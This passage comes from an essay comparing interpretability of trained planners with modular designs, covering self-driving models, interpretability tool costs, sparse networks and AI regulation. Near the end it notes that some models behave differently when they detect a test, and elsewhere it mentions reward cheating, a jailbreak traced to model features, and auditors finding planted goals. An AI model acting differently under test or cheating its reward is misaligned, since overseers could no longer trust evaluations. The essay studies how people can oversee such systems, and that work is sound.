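The last two rows are encouraging for interpretability. A linear probe read the current state from LeWorldModel as accurately as the neurosymbolic system reported it, although the probe needed true labels for training. The two systems differed in prediction. After 40 imagined moves, the probe's score for the agent and the door fell to 0.86, or to 0.57 when LeWorldModel had trained on 50 games instead of 3,200. These errors came from the learned world model, so a better probe might not have helped. As in Sokoban, a memory laid out like the board also made the network much easier to read.

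### Language-model agents with a second world model

In an ordinary language-model agent, a single model predicts what each action will do and also chooses the action. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, add a small trained network that makes its own predictions. Their tasks are graphs of steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The language model sees the small network's predictions, chooses an action and writes down the result it expects. Software then compares the two predictions:

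agreement = (steps that both expect to change) / (steps that at least one expects to change).

If the language model predicts that steps A and B will change and the network predicts that B and C will, the agreement is 1/3. When agreement is low, the language model has to revise its prediction or its action.

This paper measures prediction errors as well as task success. In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, adding the second model reduced the share of steps where the agent's written prediction was wrong from 17.6% to 3.5%, but success was 100% with or without it. Other live runs on one of the four benchmarks had success rates of 75.5% and 79.5%, so these tasks weren't always so easy. The larger gain that the paper emphasises, from 66.8% to 83.8%, comes from a simulator that imitates the language model's behaviour.

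The written expectations may still be a poor guide to why the agent acts. In another live test, the agent had to follow links through a database of facts. Without the second model, it succeeded 83.3% of the time even though 88.8% of its predictions were wrong, so its choices can't have depended much on their accuracy. The main experiments include removing some of the small network's predictions, but not changing one by hand to see whether the agent's plan changes as intended.

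A second paper by Song and Cai, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2027), makes a stronger claim about editing. They study agents that work through several services, such as payment and delivery for an online shop. Their system learns a map of which services affect which others. They say that people can add or remove a link in this map without retraining one large world model. This is useful, but an overseer would also need the map to be right.

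The paper proves that, given enough trials, the map will probably contain every real link. But the proof doesn't limit how many false links the map contains, and the rule it relies on accepts a link as soon as one trial supports it. Suppose the system detects a real link in 20% of trials, and a coincidence passes as a link in 5% of trials. After 20 trials, the map would miss a given real link about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰) but contain a given false one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The system also checks timing and direction, which should make coincidences rarer.

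### Three designs for a self-driving car

Engineers have built self-driving systems in both ways, so driving allows a comparison on a much larger task. A classical stack is a chain of modules, and *MoDitector* (2025) describes the usual four. Perception turns sensor data into boxes around objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control carries it out. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), path planning in these systems mostly follows written rules, which often adapt poorly to varied real traffic.

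After a crash, an investigator can check what each module passed to the next. If a cyclist was missing from the perception module's list of detected objects, for instance, that module was at fault. But according to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), errors build up along the chain of modules, and the hand-overs restrict what information gets through.

An end-to-end system such as Openpilot uses one network to turn camera images into driving commands. Many research networks instead output the path that the car should follow over the next few seconds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that outputting a path makes these networks easier to inspect, since people can apply safety constraints to the path. The path shows what the car is about to do, but not which objects affected the network's output.

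UniAD, a hybrid research model from 2023, has trained modules that track objects, map the road, forecast movement and predict which space will be occupied. People can display what each module produces. But UniAD's planner is also a trained network, and it uses the modules' internal features, not just the boxes and maps that people see, so an accurate display doesn't guarantee that the planner used what it shows. A final step then moves the planned path away from space that the model predicts will be occupied.

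### Whether the planner uses what people can read

Early tests suggested that some planners hardly use the system's perception of the scene. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) gave blank camera images to VAD, a model similar to UniAD. VAD's perception of the scene collapsed, but its planned path changed little, because it still received the car's own speed and movement. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports the reverse test. Halving the speed given to VAD raised the average error of its path from about 0.6 metres to 3.05 metres.

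This is partly because these results come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in which most manoeuvres are simple. In *M3CAD* (2025), a small planner that relies on the car's own speed, acceleration and steering did slightly better than UniAD on nuScenes (an average error of 0.35 metres against 0.46). On more varied drives, it did far worse than UniAD (2.04 metres against 0.46). UniAD must therefore get important information from its sensors on harder drives, though that information might come from features that the display doesn't show.

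Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested individual objects. Some of them work for the carmaker Geely. They audited SparseDrive, a model that keeps a separate list of numbers for each object it detects. They removed one object at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. To decide whether an object should matter, they calculated

plausibility = detection confidence × the larger of (overlap with the car's path, urgency of a collision) × a weight for the type of object.

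The plausibility score is high for a car directly ahead and close to zero for an object well off the road. On average, objects that could affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as objects that couldn't, so the planner uses the detected objects, and mostly the relevant ones. But in individual frames, an irrelevant object sometimes moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The audit takes each object's position and speed from the model's own perception, so if the model puts a car in the wrong place, the plausibility score will be wrong too.

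Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan, which gives people an intermediate output they can read. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of such models with and without different kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, while leaving out the car's state, its history and the navigation goal lowered them a lot. A version with neither images nor reasoning matched or beat the full one. These results show that a model can plan equally well without the reasoning. They are weaker evidence that a model trained to write reasoning doesn't use it, although the researchers also found that such models attended mostly to the other inputs while planning.

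### Replacing UniAD's planner

In a more direct experiment, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen textbook planners. These could use only outputs with a defined meaning, such as detected objects, forecasts and a map of the drivable road. If those outputs left out too much of the information needed for driving, the textbook planners should have driven badly.

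Nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better than UniAD's own planner in a simulator that builds realistic camera images from recorded drives. The best one raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In one scenario with a stationary car 20 metres ahead, UniAD's learned planner keeps driving and hits the car after four seconds, while the best textbook planner treats the detected car as an obstacle and drives around it. An overseer watching the display would have seen the car and might have expected UniAD to avoid it.

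UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look blames the learned planner for those crashes. The cause of the other 151 is less clear, because the textbook planner may have made its own mistakes. The result shows that the readable outputs contained enough information to drive better than UniAD did. Look also replaced one part without retraining the rest, as modular design promises. However, the result comes from a single-author preprint and one simulator, and it doesn't show that learned planners are worse in general. The textbook planners also gained nothing against cars that steered at them.

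### Labels on large networks

A label describes what engineers want a part to pass on, but a trained part may pass on more. A box on UniAD's display gives an object's position and size, while the features behind it may also record that the street looks like one where drivers usually slow down. If the planner learns to use that information, the car can brake for a reason nobody sees, even when every box is correct. Larger parts have more room for such unlabelled information. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) divides a system into a planner, a coordinator and executors, but each is a GPT-2-style transformer. Sahoo and Junkin still needed attention maps and activation diagrams to study what these parts were doing. Their claim that the division reduces cheating on the reward rests on 50 test samples and a correlation.

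### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would give two real systems the same job and the same tests. For driving, overseers might have to predict what the car will do in new situations, find the cause of a crash, and make the car leave more room around parked cars without changing its other behavior. It is unfair to compare a trained driving network with the grid planner, or a small, well-understood network with a modular system full of trained parts.

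None of these driving studies makes the same edits to both designs, but researchers have started to read and edit the internals of end-to-end networks. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used probes to find three networks' predictions about surrounding cars, then changed those predictions. The networks' plans, as measured by another probe, changed in a moderate share of cases (36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64). Some of the unchanged plans may have been right, since a different forecast for a distant car often shouldn't affect the plan. In a classical stack, an edited forecast always reaches the planner, but keeping the same path may likewise be correct.

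*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) goes further by adjusting concepts inside an end-to-end model while it runs, without retraining. The adjusted model scored better on a standard driving measure and replaced risky attempts to make progress with safer paths. Other readings have been less useful. In one example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), adding a clear stop sign to the camera image shortened the planned path only slightly.

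The chess study is closer to a fair comparison, because it tested the same Leela network with and without a separate search. Look's experiment makes a similar comparison for driving, and it also shows how a readable planner makes bad driving easier to explain. The weakest of his four methods for choosing the car's speed scored 29.4 on average, below UniAD's planner. He could attribute the low score to the settings he had tuned for that method, with which the car barely accelerated from its starting speed and covered little of the route. An engineer trying to fix this would know which settings to examine. Replacing UniAD's planner also let him attribute 31 crashes to it, but an engineer would still have to find their cause inside a trained network.

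## Costs, and whether rules should require separate parts

A developer who doesn't want to build a planner from separate parts can argue that interpreting the trained network costs less and makes the planner just as safe. Researchers have published enough figures to check part of this claim, but far fewer on the cost of building from parts.

### Training the tools

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are networks too, and training them is cheap for small models. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports times for Gemma-2-2B on a single A100 graphics processor: 8.2 hours for sparse autoencoders and 34.4 for a cross-layer transcoder. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a model with one billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost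 about $400. Compression reduced the storage needed for activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

The final training run often uses less compute than the rest of the project. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists about 140 H200-hours for five transcoders covering all layers of Gemma 3 4B, but about 300 for experiments on just one layer.

The computing time needed also rises steeply with model size. Cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma 2 models take an estimated 210 H100-hours at 2 billion parameters and 3,844 at 9 billion, because the larger model needs more features and more training text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that a multi-layer tool's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 sizes.

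Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its first public set of autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, although the set also covered other models. For the next set, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The Gemma 3 models that these tools help to explain have about 88 billion parameters in total, counting the base and chat versions separately, so the tools are more than ten times as large.

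No one has published how much compute it would take to cover a frontier model this thoroughly. Even if it took 15% of the training compute, a company that had already paid for the training could presumably afford it.

### Analyst time

Reading a network's plans takes human labor even after the tools are built. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) put the effort at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts only tens of words long. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a figure of one to two researcher-hours for grouping and naming the features in one graph. At two hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person a full working year.

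Language models can now do much of this work. Patel and colleagues had one describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 61 cents for a denser one. The method found a group for the unstated step in 97 of 100 questions that had one, such as "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions differently and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that drew harmful advice from an 8-billion-parameter model.

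Cheap labels let researchers search for behavior they hadn't thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which would have cost about $50 at 5 cents each. A language model picked ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence never mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river, so it may have been planning ahead. Testing that would still require an intervention on the model, which the 5 cents per graph doesn't cover.

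### Paying again for each new model

Developers usually have to train and label features again for every model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tried to avoid this by training one set of features for four models with about a billion parameters each. The shared features kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate autoencoders achieved. Developers can add a new model later by training only its translation into and out of the shared features, and can then reuse the existing descriptions. However, replacing the models' activations with reconstructions from the shared features disturbed their predictions somewhat more than using reconstructions from separate autoencoders.

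Further training of the same model seems less of a problem. In *SAEPO* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model still worked on that model after reinforcement learning on maths or code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features stayed the same.

That keeps costs down, but an overseer would worry most about what training had added. A new goal could be among the few percent of features that changed, or in the part of the activations that the old autoencoder can't reconstruct.

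### The price of separate parts

The evidence on performance is mixed. The Sokoban network with no designed search solved 99% of levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a module for simulating moves. Leela's hand-written search solved almost all the puzzles its network missed, but it examined up to 2,048 positions per move instead of one. Textbook planners also drove better than the learned planner they replaced, at least in one simulator.

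Building planners from separate parts also takes engineering labour. The neurosymbolic grid system needed a complete set of correct rules, and none of these studies reports how long its modules took to write. No figure exists for language-model agents, because nobody has built a modular planner that does the same range of work. A modular system with trained parts will also need some interpretability work, so both approaches require some of it.

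Whether interpretability takes fewer resources therefore depends on what people want to learn from it. Using it to find faults in an existing network clearly takes fewer resources than rebuilding the system. But an overseer may want to know that no second goal affects the choice of action. Checking this takes an afternoon of reading code for the grid planner, but nobody can currently do it for a large trained network.

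### Networks with most weights removed

Some developers try to train networks that are easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less able to spread one concept across many neurons.

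The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. A circuit of nine connections closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

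Another circuit shows how this legibility can help an overseer predict failures on untested inputs. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose it writes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then produced it with long lists. It also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

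*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights that remain in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Sparse models also don't save much analyst time yet, because the researchers needed about a day for each of the three circuits they explained in detail. All 20 tasks were choices between two next tokens, so they don't show whether a plan in a sparse network would be readable.

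Training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, may take less compute. In a preliminary test, changing the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to write the other kind. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this only for important behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking.

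### Assigning knowledge to regions

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store something, using a method called gradient routing that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. With routing, the developer labels some examples and blocks their adjustments outside a chosen region. In the grid network, developers could let examples with mud change only one block of neurons. If the method worked, removing that block would stop the agent from avoiding mud.

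Cloud and colleagues used routing to remove selected knowledge from language models, and to separate the parts of a small reinforcement-learning agent responsible for different behaviours. It worked even when they had labels for only some of the relevant examples. With routing, people know which part of a network to examine and what they can switch off, but the numbers inside that part remain as hard to read as before. Developers also have to know what to label, so they can't label examples of a goal they don't suspect. The method can reduce performance on material the developer wanted to keep, and there is no figure for how much it would do so in a large planner.

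### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, one part of a network predicts concepts that people chose and named from the input, and the rest computes the output from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. A doctor could correct a wrong concept, such as the narrowing of a joint, and the final grade would change accordingly.

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays. An ordinary network misidentified about 18% of the bird photographs, while a bottleneck network misidentified about 20% when its two halves were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. But training them together can make the concepts' names misleading, as it did with the imaginary walls.

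For a planner, the bottleneck could sit between perception and search, like the list of detected objects in a self-driving car. How much it would hurt performance would depend on whether people could list everything that matters. That seems feasible for a warehouse robot but much less so for an assistant that answers email.

### What the law asks for

No major AI law requires developers to build planners from separate parts. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends a "modular approach" to software, meaning modules of limited size with defined interfaces. A goal could still be spread across several of these modules.

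Some proposals come closer to requiring separate parts. Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose an explicit world model, a written safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. This is a research programme, not a draft law, and the system being checked could still be an unreadable network.

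The EU AI Act focuses on what a system's users can understand and control. When its duties for high-risk systems take effect, they will cover uses such as screening job applicants and running critical infrastructure. Cars mostly have their own approval rules. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. Depending on the risk, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it.

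Either design could meet these articles. The grid planner can show its route and wait for approval. A trained network could come with test results, warnings about situations it handles badly, and a stop button. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, but only as something overseers should take into account where available. Neither article requires anyone to locate a goal or a plan. A modular planner could also fail to meet them, for example if it acted too fast for anyone to intervene.

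### Architecture or results

An architecture rule is attractive because an inspector can check compliance before release, without waiting for better science. The inspector reads the code and confirms that the search receives only the goal and the world model's predictions.

But a developer could satisfy a carelessly worded rule requiring separate parts by training two large networks together and calling them "planner" and "world model". To prevent this, the rule would need a further requirement, such as passing the test of swapping in a different goal module, which would make it partly a rule about results.

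A rule about results would set tests and accept any system that passed. Regulators could require that people be able to predict the system's behaviour on new cases, or that auditors be able to find goals deliberately planted in copies of it. Such a rule would allow methods nobody has invented yet, and would also catch a modular planner with a badly specified goal.

Good tests don't exist yet. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers don't even agree on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. Behavioural tests also need many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in *n* cases, a tester needs about 3*n* trials without a failure, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those in the test, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

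Rudin also suggested a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. I think this is the most useful rule to start with for planners. It would forbid nothing, and it would provide the missing figures on how much accuracy, if any, interpretable planners give up.

### Promises and displacement

A developer can always say that interpretability will be ready by the time it is needed. In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Research needs goals like that, but they don't protect anyone if they are missed. If the method comes late, companies will already depend on systems that nobody can read, and replacing them will cost more than building differently would have. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting a consequence for missing the date, such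 as limiting the autonomy of systems that haven't passed an agreed test by then.

Defenders of end-to-end systems reply that a mandate may push capability towards developers who ignore it, in other countries or out of regulators' sight. How much this matters depends on how expensive it is to comply. Almost everyone would have a reason to evade a requirement to use weight-sparse networks, which need 100 times the compute or more. But requiring a separate planner in a warehouse robot might cost developers so little that few would bother to evade the rule.

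The reply applies equally to any expensive results test, so it isn't an argument against modular design in particular. Governments can limit the displacement by regulating sales and use instead of development, as the EU does when it applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell in its market. Such rules still don't cover systems that a developer outside the market builds and uses only for itself.
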